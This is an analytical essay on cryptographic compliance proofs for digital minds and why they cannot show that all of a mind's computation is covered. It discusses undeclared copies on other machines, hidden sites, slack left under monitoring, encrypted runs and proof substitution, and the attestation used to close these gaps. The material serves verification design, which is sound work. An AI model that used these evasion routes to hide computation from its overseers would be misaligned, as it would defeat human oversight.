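# Binding compliance proofs to all the computation a digital mind performs

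## What a compliance proof establishes

A digital mind is a mind that exists as computation on hardware, such as an emulation of a human brain or an AI system whose interests matter morally. A compliance proof is a cryptographic proof that one run of a program obeyed a stated rule. Cryptographers know how to build such proofs so that whoever checks one learns nothing about the run except that it obeyed the rule. A digital mind could use one to show that its thinking stayed within the law while keeping its thoughts private.

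Suppose a mind runs on one machine for a day and in the evening publishes a proof that all its thinking on that machine obeyed the rule. During the same day, a second copy of the mind ran on another machine, received other inputs, and did what the rule forbids. The mind broke the rule, even though the published proof is valid and everything it establishes is true.

Compliance proofs for minds are hypothetical so far. Existing ones let the makers of machine-learning models prove facts about how they trained or ran those models. The same gap exists there, because a proof system handles a computation the same way whether or not the computation is a mind.

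### Why regulate thinking at all

Human law mostly leaves thought alone, partly because a private thought does no direct harm to anyone else. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) gives reasons to doubt that this would hold for digital minds. An AI might be able to create conscious beings within its own mind and abuse them there, which is usually called "mind crime". Bostrom and Shulman infer that protective rules may have to monitor and restrict harm that takes place wholly inside an AI's private thought. They offer this point tentatively, in a long list of propositions that they are not ready to endorse outright.

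The abuse need not be malicious. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an online encyclopedia entry, gives the example of a machine that tries to predict a man named Fred. Better predictions need more detailed models, and a sufficiently detailed model of Fred may itself be a person, though not necessarily Fred. If the machine models a million hypotheses about an unhappy Fred and deletes each one that the evidence rules out, it may cause a great deal of suffering and then a great many deaths. Routine work could raise the same worry if the most efficient sub-program for allocating memory were reflective enough to be a person. Someone who observed only the machine's outward behaviour would notice none of this.

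All of this presupposes that computation can be conscious, which Bostrom and Shulman accept and John Searle, among others, denied. If Searle was right, there is no conscious mind to protect, but some reasons for rules would remain. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an AI able to reconstruct a person's inner thoughts from public behaviour might violate that person's privacy merely by thinking.

One answer to how much a regulator would have to see comes from Access, Monitor, Prevent, a strategy against suffering in digital minds. Under it, nobody may create an advanced digital system unless a chain of small changes, each preserving how the system functions, could in principle link it to a normally functioning human. The classic chain replaces a brain's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. If experience changed drastically somewhere along the chain, an engineer could switch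 a subject back and forth across that point, and the subject's experience of red would change to green and back without the subject noticing. Defenders of the strategy find that implausible and conclude that the system at the digital end has experiences much like the human's. The strategy relies on this conclusion for access to the system's experiences. Monitors then track each system's functional states, and operators keep it out of the states that mark suffering in humans.

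The strategy would prevent suffering in all advanced digital systems only if everybody adopted it. Partial adoption would only lower the risk. The strategy also favours brain emulations, which by some estimates could run up to a million times faster than a brain and which their owners could copy like any other software. If one emulation is perfectly monitored while an unmonitored copy runs elsewhere, the situation is the same as in the case of the two machines. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one, other things equal, so the second machine matters morally as much as the first. They also conclude that society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can run a mind, including privately owned computers.

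### Statements, witnesses and traces

In a proof system, a prover tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier checks the proof. ZKProof (2022), an open initiative to standardise such proofs, distinguishes the instance from the witness. The instance is the public data that the claim is about, and both parties know it. The witness is the secret data that makes the claim true, and only the prover needs to know it. The statement is the claim that some witness fits the instance in the required way. For a proof of adulthood, the instance might be a tamper-resistant identity chip and the witness a signed date of birth.

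In a chess example from the same document, the instance is a position on the board, the witness is a sequence of legal moves, and the statement is that legal play can reach the position. The computer's version of the sequence of moves is an execution trace, which is a complete record of the machine's state after every step. The trace of a digital mind is therefore a complete record of what it thought, so the mind would want to keep the trace as the witness and hand over only a proof. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes how programmers make a trace provable by encoding the computation as a circuit of arithmetic operations that takes the public inputs and the private witness. They build the circuit so that its conditions hold only if each step follows from the one before.

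The prover also needs to fix secret data in advance, which it does by publishing a commitment, a short value computed from the data. The commitment is binding, so the prover cannot later pass off other data as the original, and hiding, so the verifier learns nothing about the data from it. In ZkAudit, one of the systems that *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) surveys, a model provider first commits to the training data and the trained weights, and proves that those commitments came out of training. Auditors may later ask for the value of any function of the committed data and weights, and the provider cannot change either to suit the question.

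Completeness and soundness describe how far the verifier can rely on the verdict. A system is complete if the verifier accepts whenever the statement is true and both sides follow the protocol. It is sound if no prover, however it misbehaves, can get a false statement past an honest verifier except with very small probability. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989), the founding paper of the field, points out that the verifier need only trust its own coin tosses, and need not trust the prover's machine or even know its program. Many practical systems are sound only against provers with bounded computing power. A very intelligent mind is still a bounded prover unless it breaks the mathematical assumptions behind the scheme.

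In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), for example, the soundness of the training proofs means that a trainer cannot substitute other weights for the committed ones, change the declared architecture or objective, or claim a score that the committed weights do not attain.

### Zero knowledge as simulation

Defining what it means for the verifier to learn nothing is harder. Goldwasser and colleagues define the verifier's view as its own random bits and every message exchanged with the prover. A protocol is zero-knowledge if an efficient algorithm that never talks to the prover can, for every true statement, generate views with the same probability distribution, or with one that no efficient test can tell apart from it. The verifier then learns nothing from the exchange, because it could have generated such a view itself. The definition covers verifiers that cheat to try to trick the prover and verifiers that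 start with outside information. It applies to messages, but physicists have since adapted the idea to measurements of physical objects.

One of their protocols shows how this works. Two numbers x and y are public, and the prover claims that y is a square modulo x, meaning that the square of some whole number leaves the same remainder as y when divided by x. For large x, nobody knows a fast way to decide this without the factors of x. In each round, the prover picks a random square u modulo x and sends it to the verifier, who flips a coin. The prover must then send a square root of u if the coin lands heads, or of u times y if it lands tails. If y is not a square, u and uy cannot both have square roots modulo x, so a cheating prover fails each round with probability at least one half and passes m rounds with probability at most 1 in 2ᵐ.

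Someone who doesn't know the root of y can forge a round by choosing the coin first, picking a random w, and setting u to w² for heads or w² divided by y for tails. The resulting triple of u, coin and w looks exactly like a genuine round because the record doesn't show the order in which its parts were chosen. If a dishonest verifier chooses its coin after looking at u, the forger guesses the coin and discards wrong guesses, which takes two tries on average. So although the live exchange was persuasive, an outsider could have made a transcript just like it.

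This result generalises beyond squares. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that every statement with an efficiently checkable witness has a zero-knowledge proof, provided that secure encryption exists. If a program can efficiently check a rule, the trace of a run that follows the rule is such a witness. In principle, then, compliance proofs are available for a very wide range of rules.

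### A mind with one number in it

In a toy example, a mind's entire state is a number from 0 to 99, its level of distress. At each step, the program P adds an input from the outside world to this number. The rule R requires that distress never rise above 80. The mind starts at 50 and receives three inputs, +10, −20 and +15, so its trace is 50, 60, 40, 55.

Before it begins, the mind publishes a commitment to 50. The commitment includes a random value, because otherwise a verifier could compute the commitments to all hundred possible states and see which one matched. After three steps, the mind publishes a commitment to 55. It then proves that it knows a starting state, three inputs and a final state such that the starting and final states match the commitments, each state follows from the previous one under P, and no state exceeds 80. The verifier checks the proof using P, R, the number of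 steps and the two commitments, and accepts it without learning any of the states or inputs.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) presents a scheme of this form for adapting a language model to new data. The public part contains digests of the starting and final states, a digest of the policy, a commitment to the data, and the verdict on the policy. When the verifier accepts, with overwhelming probability "there exist witnesses" (training batches, activations and optimizer states) that satisfy the program's equations. If a trainer swaps in a forbidden sample, skips an update or alters a setting, the proof fails.

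The procedure stays public in all these schemes. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that in proofs of training, the procedure is in effect part of the verification algorithm, so the proof cannot hide it. This would probably be acceptable for a brain emulation, because the program would be a generic emulator and everything personal would be in the state. A mind whose character lies in its code would reveal more about itself.

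### One run and every run

Written out, the statement that the toy mind proved is

∃τ [ τ is a run of P from s, and R(τ) ]

or in words, there exists a run τ of program P from state s that satisfies R. Here s is the state behind the first commitment, and the second commitment fixes where the run ends. The regulator wanted something else:

∀τ [ if τ is in U, then R(τ) ]

where U is the set of all runs subject to the rule. What belongs in U is a hard question in its own right, but for the toy it is enough that two runs do. Let a copy of the mind start at 50 on another machine and receive +20, +20 and −10. Its trace is 50, 70, 90, 80, and the second step breaks the rule. The first statement is still true and the second is now false.

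The two formulas have different quantifiers, and the upper one concerns a mathematical object while the lower one concerns events. A proof that legal play can reach a chess position does not establish that anyone has reached it in a game, or how often. In the same way, the compliance proof does not show when or where the run happened, or how many machines carried it out. An exact repetition of the first trace would satisfy R again, since the same program with the same inputs does the same thing. But it could still break a rule that limits copying, and on Bostrom and Shulman's view it doubles whatever experience the run contained.

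Better cryptography would not enable a compliance proof to rule out undeclared computation. Suppose that in one case the mind carries out only the declared run, and in another it also carries out an undeclared, rule-breaking run on a second machine. The prover follows the protocol with the same trace in both cases, so its messages have the same distribution. The verifier's view is therefore the same, and so is its probability of accepting. Completeness requires that probability to be close to one in the first case, so it is close to one in the second too. This does not violate soundness, because the statement that the mind proved is true in both cases.

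This argument does not depend on a hardness assumption, a key length or an error rate, so improving any of them would not change its conclusion. The conclusion would also hold without zero knowledge, because even if the mind revealed the first machine's entire trace, the verifier would still know nothing about the second machine.

A mind could try to prove the universal statement directly by committing to a list of its runs and proving that every run on the list satisfies R. This is feasible, but it moves the difficulty to a new claim, coverage, which is that the list leaves nothing out. ("Completeness" already names a property concerning honest provers.) The theorem of Goldreich and colleagues needs a witness that an algorithm can check, and no such string exists for "no other machine ran this mind on Tuesday." A verifier can't tell from the list whether an entry is missing, and an undeclared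 run produces no message, so there is no failed proof for anyone to notice.

A better attempt is to prove something about the program. If P cannot break R from any state on any input, then every copy of P complies wherever it runs, and one proof covers them all. This may work well for a narrow program, but it has two problems for a mind. First, the other machine may run a different program on the same memories, which a proof about P doesn't cover. Second, minds are general. Arbital points out, in discussing tests of personhood, that no one can approve, once and for all, a class of programs rich enough to carry out any computation, because some programs in that class will encode people.

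The verifier needs evidence that would differ if there had been a second run, such as a machine's power draw or its spare capacity. Research on verifying AI between rival parties separates confirming declared work from checking for undeclared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats showing that a declared workload really ran as one subgoal, and accounting for the rest of the available computing power as a separate exercise. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) assumes that the declared work ran, leaving the confirmation to zero-knowledge proofs, re-execution and similar methods, and examines what a verifier can learn about undeclared work from a trusted power meter. The two tasks also support each other, because a verifier who has accounted for the prover's computing power can cap the amount available for faking a declaration.

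### Mind, host and verifier

Textbook proofs have two parties, a prover and a verifier, but compliance proofs for digital minds involve three: the mind, the host that owns and runs the hardware, and the verifier. Either the mind or the host may act as the prover.

In commercial AI, the host usually produces the proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes users who send prompts or private data to be processed on someone else's hardware and see only the result. A proof attached to the result gives them assurance about "a precisely specified computation". If the host is running a digital mind, the mind itself may want that assurance, because Bostrom and Shulman warn that digital minds could be copied, imprisoned or mistreated inside a computer without anyone outside seeing it. But a proof that the host ran the mind under decent conditions does not show what the host did with a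 second copy, and the mind on the first machine can see no more of this than the verifier can. Zero knowledge also hides the mind's thoughts only from the verifier. On ordinary hardware the host can still read the mind's memory, and the host is the party from which the mind most needs privacy.

Still, a host with its own interests is useful to a verifier, because it knows which machines it ran and for whom, and it may be willing to contradict a mind that leaves something out. A careful designer will not count on this. *Training Witnesses* (2026), a scheme for proving how someone trained a model, assumes that the attacker has full user-level control over the training script, data pipeline, memory and storage, and that the parties may collude. It relies instead on the engineering assumption that the attacker cannot forge, extract or modify one particular virtual machine.

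When a digital mind owns its hardware, the mind, host and prover are the same party. This gives the mind the most privacy, because no separate host can read its memory and a zero-knowledge proof keeps its thoughts from everyone. It also gives the verifier the least assurance that the proof covers all the mind's computation, because only the mind knows whether a second machine exists, and it has a reason to hide one and decides what to declare. The verifier then faces the situation that *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* assumes throughout, where the prover controls the workload, number formats, clocks and idle states, and the verifier trusts little besides its own meter.

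*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), on auditing AI systems in zero knowledge, describes protecting confidential data without any trust in hardware vendors as a strength of full proofs. But a proof that needs no trust in the hardware is equally valid from any machine, so it cannot tie a self-hosting mind to one machine. A verifier who wants to rule out a second machine has to trust something about the hardware, which in this case belongs to the mind.

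## What counts as all the computation of one mind

Coverage is the claim that a mind's declaration leaves out no computation subject to the rule. To state it exactly, treat each run as an event, in which a particular machine executes a particular program on particular inputs between two moments. Let U be the set of events subject to the rule during some period, and D the set of events that the mind has declared. Coverage for that period is the claim

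U ⊆ D

or in words, every event in U is also in D. The definition uses events because two machines that step through the same trace carry out two runs, and a declaration that lists the trace once covers only one of them.

To show that the mind obeyed the rule, the verifier needs a valid compliance proof for every declared trace as well as coverage. It also needs assurance that the machine actually went through each declared trace, because a proof establishes only that such a run exists. If all three conditions hold, every event in U obeyed the rule.

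Coverage is the claim that no event in U lies outside D. Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* why negative claims like this carry a heavier burden of proof. A state can show that it has nuclear weapons by detonating one, but it has no comparable way to show that it has none. Verifiers can make some progress by counting an input whose total is finite and known, such as computing power. The more of it they can trace to declared work, the less remains for anything else. This usually shows that the events in U but outside D add up to at most σ operations, where an operation is one step of arithmetic. We call σ the slack, and strict coverage means a slack of zero.

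### The mind, the machine and the site

The definition does not specify what U includes. A regulator could count the runs of one mind, the work of one machine or the work at one site.

| What U contains | What coverage proves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Every run of one mind, on any hardware | The declaration lists all the mind's runs, wherever they took place | Other minds, including any that share its hardware |
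| All work on one machine | Nothing undeclared ran on that machine, for anyone | The mind's runs on every other machine |
| All work on any hardware inside a site's boundary | Nothing undeclared ran inside, even on a machine that nobody listed | The mind's runs outside the boundary, including work it sent out over a network |

In the earlier toy example, the mind's declared run kept its distress within the limit of 80, but a copy on a second machine exceeded it. The proof still covers all the computation on the declared machine. If the copy ran in the next room, the proof doesn't cover all the computation at the site, and a verifier who checks the site might notice. If the copy ran in another city, the proof covers all the computation at the site but not all the computation of the mind.

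A proof that covers all the computation at a site also covers all the computation on each machine there. A proof that covers a machine shows that all of a mind's computation is covered only if the verifier also knows that the mind ran nowhere else, which would be true if the mind were hosted in only one place. A proof that covers a mind does not necessarily cover its whole machine, because the host may run other programs there.

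Counting by machine requires everyone who shares the machine to declare their work too, because otherwise the verifier cannot tell their computation from the mind's. But it suits rules that protect any mind that might be suffering on the hardware, since the verifier need not know which mind the computation belongs to.

### Which runs belong to the mind

Counting computation by mind matches what most rules would demand of a person, but it needs a test for which events are runs of that mind. Copying makes such a test hard to devise. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) leaves it unclear whether an exact copy would be a new person or another instance of the person copied.

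In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined surgeons dividing a man's brain and placing each half in a new body, so that two people wake with his memories and character. The man cannot be identical to both, since they are two people, and nothing favours one over the other. Parfit concluded that what matters in such cases is psychological continuity rather than identity. This continuity consists of overlapping chains of memory, intention and character, and it connects the original man to each of the two people.

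For exact copies, the rule should define U to include every run that is continuous with the committed starting state. If a mind copies itself, U then includes both copies and the declaration has to list both. If a regulator instead defined U by identity and also held, as some philosophers do, that a person who divides ceases to exist, a mind could end all its obligations by copying itself.

A copy that has diverged for a year is harder to classify. Parfit distinguished continuity from connectedness, which is the number of direct links between a person at two times, such as remembering an experience or acting on an earlier intention. After a year apart, each copy is still continuous with the state at which they split, but neither remembers the other's year or acts on the other's plans. They are plausibly two minds by then, but because connectedness comes in degrees, Parfit's account gives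 no date when one mind became two.

The regulator therefore has to choose when a copy counts as a separate mind. A workable rule would keep all descendants of a committed state in the same U until a copy registers as a separate mind and takes over its own declarations. If the regulator sets a length of time instead, it should measure time as the mind experiences it, because at a thousand times human speed, a year of divergence takes less than nine hours. Branches could also multiply quickly, since a lineage that doubles daily would pass a billion members in a month if it had the hardware.

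Delegation raises a different question, because the computation is done by a system that was never a copy of the mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers, in *The Extended Mind* (1998), describe Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he learns in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memories. They argue that the notebook is part of his mind because he always has it with him, can easily look things up in it, trusts its contents without checking, and put the information there because he had accepted it. A calculation service that a digital mind uses for a single subproblem meets few or none of these conditions, so its work stays outside U. But if the mind keeps its memories on a rented server and relies on them constantly, the server's work belongs in U.

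A verifier who watches only the mind's own machine sees a message go out and a reply come back as an input, whether the reply comes from a thermometer or from a large computation elsewhere. The toy mind's input of +15 could have come from either, and the proof would be the same. Clark and Chalmers argue mainly about beliefs and reasoning, and they allow that experience may depend only on what happens inside the head, so their argument gives little help with a rule meant to prevent suffering.

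A hired agent may have moral standing itself. Clark and Chalmers see no reason in principle why one thinker's mind could not extend into another's, but they would require more trust and reliance than an ordinary hire involves. The agent's thoughts are then its own, and it must make its own declarations. Human law holds someone who pays another person to commit a crime liable for it, although the other person did the thinking. A rule for digital minds could similarly make a mind responsible for whom it hires, by obliging it to hire only agents whose computation is covered. If the mind hires a copy of itself, the rule for copies applies.

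A paused state on a disk performs no computation, so it adds nothing to U on any of the three counts. But anyone who holds a copy can start it in the next period, and Harack and colleagues judge it extremely difficult to demonstrate credibly that nobody has copied a piece of data. Coverage of one period therefore gives no assurance about the next.

The last case is a mind simulated within the mind. Suppose the toy mind uses a notepad to track the distress level of a second toy mind that it is imagining in full detail. The outer level never rises above 80, while the inner one reaches 95. Coverage holds because the inner mind's states are part of a declared trace. The proof is also valid because the rule limits only the outer level. The flaw is in the rule, which would have to identify minds anywhere in the trace, and that is much harder to program than a limit on one number.

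### When a physical process is a run

All three counts presuppose that there is a fact about which computations a physical object performs. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed, finite set of states and a rule for which state follows each. He relied on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) calls the simple mapping account, on which an object performs a computation if someone can pair its physical states with the computation's states so that the sequences match.

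Putnam's argument starts from the premise that an ordinary object never returns to the same total physical state, because radiation from outside keeps altering it. Suppose a rock passes through the sets of physical states s₁ to s₇ between 12:00 and 12:07, one set per minute, and an automaton alternates between states A and B. Let a mean that the rock is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and b that it is in s₂, s₄ or s₆. Over the seven minutes the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the automaton goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. The same steps appear to work for any object and any automaton without inputs.

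Putnam's argument would also apply to the toy mind. Once the mind's three inputs are fixed in advance, anyone can label four successive states of a rock 50, 70, 90 and 80, and under that labeling the rock has carried out the forbidden run. If Putnam is right, every rock on Earth adds rule-breaking events to U, and coverage is impossible because no declaration can list them all.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that Putnam has matched only a trace, the states the automaton passes through on one occasion. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to satisfy conditionals about what would happen in other circumstances. It doesn't, for two reasons. First, its passage from a to b depended on the surroundings at that moment, and slightly different weather might have sent it to another state. Second, nothing in the rock corresponds to the transitions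 the automaton could have made but didn't. The toy program turns 50 into 30 if the first input is −20, whereas the rock would have remained unchanged.

Chalmers then finds that his own objection is easy to meet. Suppose an object contains a clock, which moves reliably through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, the clock's successive states are matched to the states of the automaton's actual run. With the dial at 2, they are matched to a run that starts from a state the first run never reached, and further settings cover any remaining states. All the conditionals now hold, so any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs. Inputs make implementation only a little harder. A device that always outputs zero, given a dial and a record of its inputs, implements a program that tests numbers for primality and then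 outputs zero whatever the answer.

Chalmers's solution is to describe minds as combinatorial-state automata, a richer formalism in which the state is a list of components. Each component corresponds to its own region of the physical system and can vary independently of the others. A rule determines how each component changes given the others and the inputs. To implement the automaton, an object must have separate parts that depend on one another in the same way, and Chalmers argues that very few objects meet this condition for a complex automaton. A computer running a brain emulation would meet it, but a rock would not. On this account coverage is possible again, because U contains only the events in which some hardware has the mind's causal structure.

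Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a finite time every open system implements the trace of an automaton as it executes a program. Chalmers can grant something like this, because he denies that implementing a trace is enough to make a system cognitive. He argues that a videotape of his life would pass through the right sequence without being a cognitive system. He also acknowledges a difficulty that Tim Maudlin raised in 1989. If someone blocks a connection in a part of the system that is idle at the moment, some of the conditionals about what the system would do become false, yet it seems odd that this should remove the system's experience.

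The disagreement matters in practice when a machine loads the recorded states of a past run from a disk, one after another, without computing any of them. Chalmers's conditions exclude this replay from U. A regulator who thinks that the trace alone might carry experience would have to include it, and would then need another way to exclude Putnam's rocks.

### Runs that a verifier cannot read

Encryption usually affects only who can observe a run. The processor decrypts the data, computes on them and encrypts the result, so inside the chip the mind's states occur as they would without encryption. Homomorphic encryption, by contrast, lets a machine compute on data that stay encrypted throughout, so only the holder of the key can read the result.

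A mind run this way appears to satisfy Chalmers's conditions. Decryption is the mapping from physical states to the mind's states, each component has its own place in memory, and the machine would have made the right transition whatever the input. It also avoids Jack Copeland's objection to Putnam. Copeland rejects mappings built after the fact from a computation already known, but a decryption key exists before the run begins. However, the mind fails Peter Godfrey-Smith's condition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, physical states that stand for the same computational state must resemble one another physically, and good encryption makes two encodings of the same value look unrelated.

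A regulator would be unwise to adopt Godfrey-Smith's condition for this purpose, because any host could then take a mind out of U by encrypting it, whatever the mind went through. If encrypted runs do count, the verifier cannot expect to recognise them. The mapping exists, but finding it from the outside means breaking the encryption. Harack and colleagues note that even with substantial data on how customers use hardware, and nobody trying to hide anything, it is very difficult to classify workloads reliably. They attribute this to computation being "universal and fungible", meaning that any suitable machine can perform a given computation, and a verifier cannot tell from the machine which one it performed.

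This favours counting by machine or by site. A verifier who can show that declared work used a machine's whole capacity does not need to recognise an encrypted mind, because no capacity was left to run one. However, Shagrir, another philosopher of computation, argues that existing theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, allow one physical system to implement several complex automata at once. If implementing the right automaton is enough for having a mind, a single system might have several minds. The additional minds would use no extra capacity, so accounting for capacity could not exclude them. Nobody has shown that this could happen by accident in a real computer, and it seems unlikely for minds as complex as a human's.

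### Known sites and hidden ones

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues divide verification between rival states into subgoals adapted from an International Atomic Energy Agency framework. For declared uses of computing power, the verifier checks that each use took place as described and has the properties the rule requires. For undeclared uses, the verifier accounts for the work of known data centres and looks for undeclared chips, which might be at a separate site or inside a known data centre.

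A compliance proof for a digital mind shows that a run has the required properties, and tying the proof to a specific machine helps show that the run took place as described. Covering a machine means accounting for a known cluster of chips. Covering a site also means searching the building for chips that the host left off its list. Covering a mind requires doing all of this everywhere the mind could run, so it also requires searching for hidden sites.

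The framework counts all large-scale use of AI chips, so it doesn't need to determine which runs belong to whom. A verifier of digital minds could do the same. If it accounted for every machine able to run a mind, it would cover every mind without identifying any of them, and questions about copies and hired agents would no longer affect coverage. But it would have to monitor everyone's hardware, and the total would be reliable only if nobody was making chips in secret.

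Baker and colleagues also observe that someone who wants to hide a violation needs to defeat only one subgoal and will choose the weakest. The chance of detection is therefore roughly the lowest of the chances for each subgoal. Suppose a verifier would catch a forbidden property with probability 0.99, a false description with 0.95, undeclared work at a known site with 0.9 and a hidden site with 0.2. The verifier would catch a rational violator about 20 percent of the time, and a perfect compliance proof would not raise that figure. This estimate ignores violations split between subgoals. If the verifier can tolerate a total slack of σ, the slack at known sites and the slack in hidden hardware must add up to less than σ, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each at σ/2.

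### How large one mind is

Whether a given slack matters depends on how much computation a mind needs. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating this. He put most weight on estimates of the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. He was less persuaded by scaling up from a part whose function artificial systems can already approximate, such as the retina. He also used the brain's energy budget and the minimum energy physically required to erase information to set an upper limit, and briefly discussed the brain's communication bandwidth.

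Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He found a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible and put the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed below 10 percent. He stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus and that his choice of experts may have favoured low figures. The publisher now warns that some of the 2020 report may be outdated.

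Carlsmith's figures also estimate how much computation is enough, whereas a verifier who wants to rule out a hidden mind has to know the minimum. Carlsmith says that none of his methods directly gives the minimum, and he found the arguments for lower numbers within his preferred approach stronger than those for higher ones. He was also estimating the computation needed to match the brain's task performance, which an AI might do with much less than a faithful emulation of a particular brain would need. A cautious verifier would therefore plan for 10¹³ FLOP/s or less.

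In 2020 a V100, a data-centre chip that cost about $10,000, performed about 10¹⁴ operations a second, so ten of them could have run one mind at the central estimate of 10¹⁵. At the low end of Carlsmith's range, one chip could have run ten minds, and at the high end, one mind would have needed a thousand chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers uses that keep thousands of high-end chips busy for several months. A thousand V100s could run a hundred minds at the central estimate, so a community of that size could stay below that framework's threshold.

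Baker and colleagues chose this threshold partly to avoid intruding on small computers, and they doubt that most of their methods would work much below it. A small deployment could fall within the margin of error of power meters and similar sensors, and whistleblower programmes work less well when an operation needs few people. They think only on-chip security features and devices that intercept traffic between chips might work for small deployments. Even at large scale, they consider it feasible to verify a rule about 90 percent of a model's training data, but a rule about all of it may be infeasible to verify because a small computation could break it. A rule that no run of a mind may ever cross a limit is harder to verify for the same reason.

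The supercomputer Fugaku performs about 4×10¹⁷ operations a second. If a verifier accounted for 99 percent of that capacity, the remaining slack of 4×10¹⁵ operations a second could run four minds at human speed by the central estimate of what a mind needs, or 400 by the low estimate. By the high estimate, a mind would need 25 times the slack to think at human speed, but it could still run at one twenty-fifth of that speed, taking 25 days to do a day's thinking. A tight bound on slack therefore limits how much undeclared thinking can happen in a given time, but it does not rule out a hidden mind.

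Memory is a separate minimum requirement, because even a slow mind has to store its whole state. Carlsmith cites the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, whose brain simulation would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all its synapses. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step.

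## Tying a proof to a particular machine

A compliance proof does not show where a run happened, so a verifier who wants to tie the proof to a particular machine needs evidence that only that machine can produce. This evidence is usually a digital signature made with a secret key that never leaves the machine's chip. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

### From a fused key to a signed report

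A root of trust is a hardware component that the verifier assumes works correctly, and the other guarantees depend on it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the one in AMD's server processors, a small secure processor on the same piece of silicon as the main cores. It starts before they do and runs its own firmware. AMD sets microscopic fuses in each chip during manufacture, and the secure processor derives its signing key from them. Software on the main cores can request a signature but cannot read the key, whatever its privileges.

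The chip also needs a reliable record of what the machine has loaded. Each stage of the startup therefore computes a hash of the next stage before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the data changes. If a register holds the value r and the next stage has hash h, the new value is

r′ = H(r ∥ h)

where H is the hash function and ∥ joins two strings end to end. Software can extend the register but cannot set it to a chosen value, so the final value depends on every stage and on their order. Engineers call this measured boot, and the final value is the measurement. AMD's secure processor applies the idea to a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the physical one with others, and measures the image from which it starts.

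The next step is attestation. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and the chip signs a report containing the nonce and the measurement of the software it has loaded. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) explains that the nonce stops a machine from sending a report made before someone corrupted the machine.

The verifier then checks a chain of signatures. It uses the chip's public key to verify the report, a certificate to link that key to the manufacturer, and the manufacturer's published root key to verify the certificate. Finally, it compares the measurement with the values it expects from software it has examined. A chip will correctly sign the measurement of a program that contains a back door, because a measurement is, in the words of Asad and colleagues, "identity, not behavior". For a digital mind, a compliance proof can supply the missing evidence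 about behaviour.

The same hardware can also protect the mind from its host. AMD's chips encrypt each protected virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's software never obtains. Engineers call such an isolated region an enclave, or a trusted execution environment. The host's administrators cannot read a mind's memory inside an enclave unless someone breaks the hardware's protections. They can still switch the mind off, because AMD's design does not guarantee that the host will keep a virtual machine running.

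### What the joined statement says

Even if a chip signs the two commitments that the compliance proof uses, one to the starting state and one to the final state, the proof may describe a different run from the one the chip performed. Suppose the toy mind from earlier runs inside an enclave, starting at a distress level of 50 and ending at 55 after three inputs. The inputs +10, −20 and +15 lead from 50 to 55 without passing 80. The inputs +20, +20 and −35 also lead to 55, but they reach 90 on the way. The mind could carry out the second run and submit a compliance proof for the first, because both match the signed commitments.

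The chip therefore has to sign a commitment to the whole trace, or to the starting state and all the inputs, which together determine the trace. The mind then proves that the trace behind that commitment is a run of P and obeys R. The verifier checks the proof, the signature and the certificate, and checks that the proof and the signature refer to the same commitment. If everything passes, the verifier can conclude

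∃x ∃τ [ x is a genuine chip, x carried out τ, τ is a run of P from s, and R(τ) ]

or in words, some genuine chip x carried out a run τ of program P from state s, and τ obeyed the rule. "Genuine" means that the manufacturer certified the chip's key. The earlier statement was about a mathematical object, and this one is about an event.

The chip can also number the records it signs, using a counter that can only go up. At the end of the day, the verifier sends a fresh nonce and asks for a signed copy of the current count. If the count is 17 and the mind has handed over 16 records, one is missing.

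| Claim | Does the joined statement establish it? |
|---|---|
| Some run of P obeys R | Yes, on the proof's mathematical assumptions |
| That run took place | Yes, if the chip is sound and the measured software signs only what it executes |
| The mind has handed over every record the chip signed | Yes, with the counter, if the verifier knows which chip to ask |
| The run took place on the machine the verifier has in mind | No, any certified chip would pass |
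| The run took place in a certain building or country | No |
| The chip did nothing else | No, the counter ignores work that the software never signed |
| No other chip ran the mind | No |

The sixth row matters even on a single machine. In her post *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) points out that a report about one protected virtual machine gives no information about a second one beside it. The isolation that keeps a mind's thoughts private also hides the other virtual machines. She calculates that if a data centre had 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 1 percent of them went unreported, the hidden chips would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days. That is the strictest threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she was a fellow when she wrote the post. On Carlsmith's central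 estimate of what a mind needs, the same 1 percent could run a hundred minds at human speed.

### Some genuine chip, or this one

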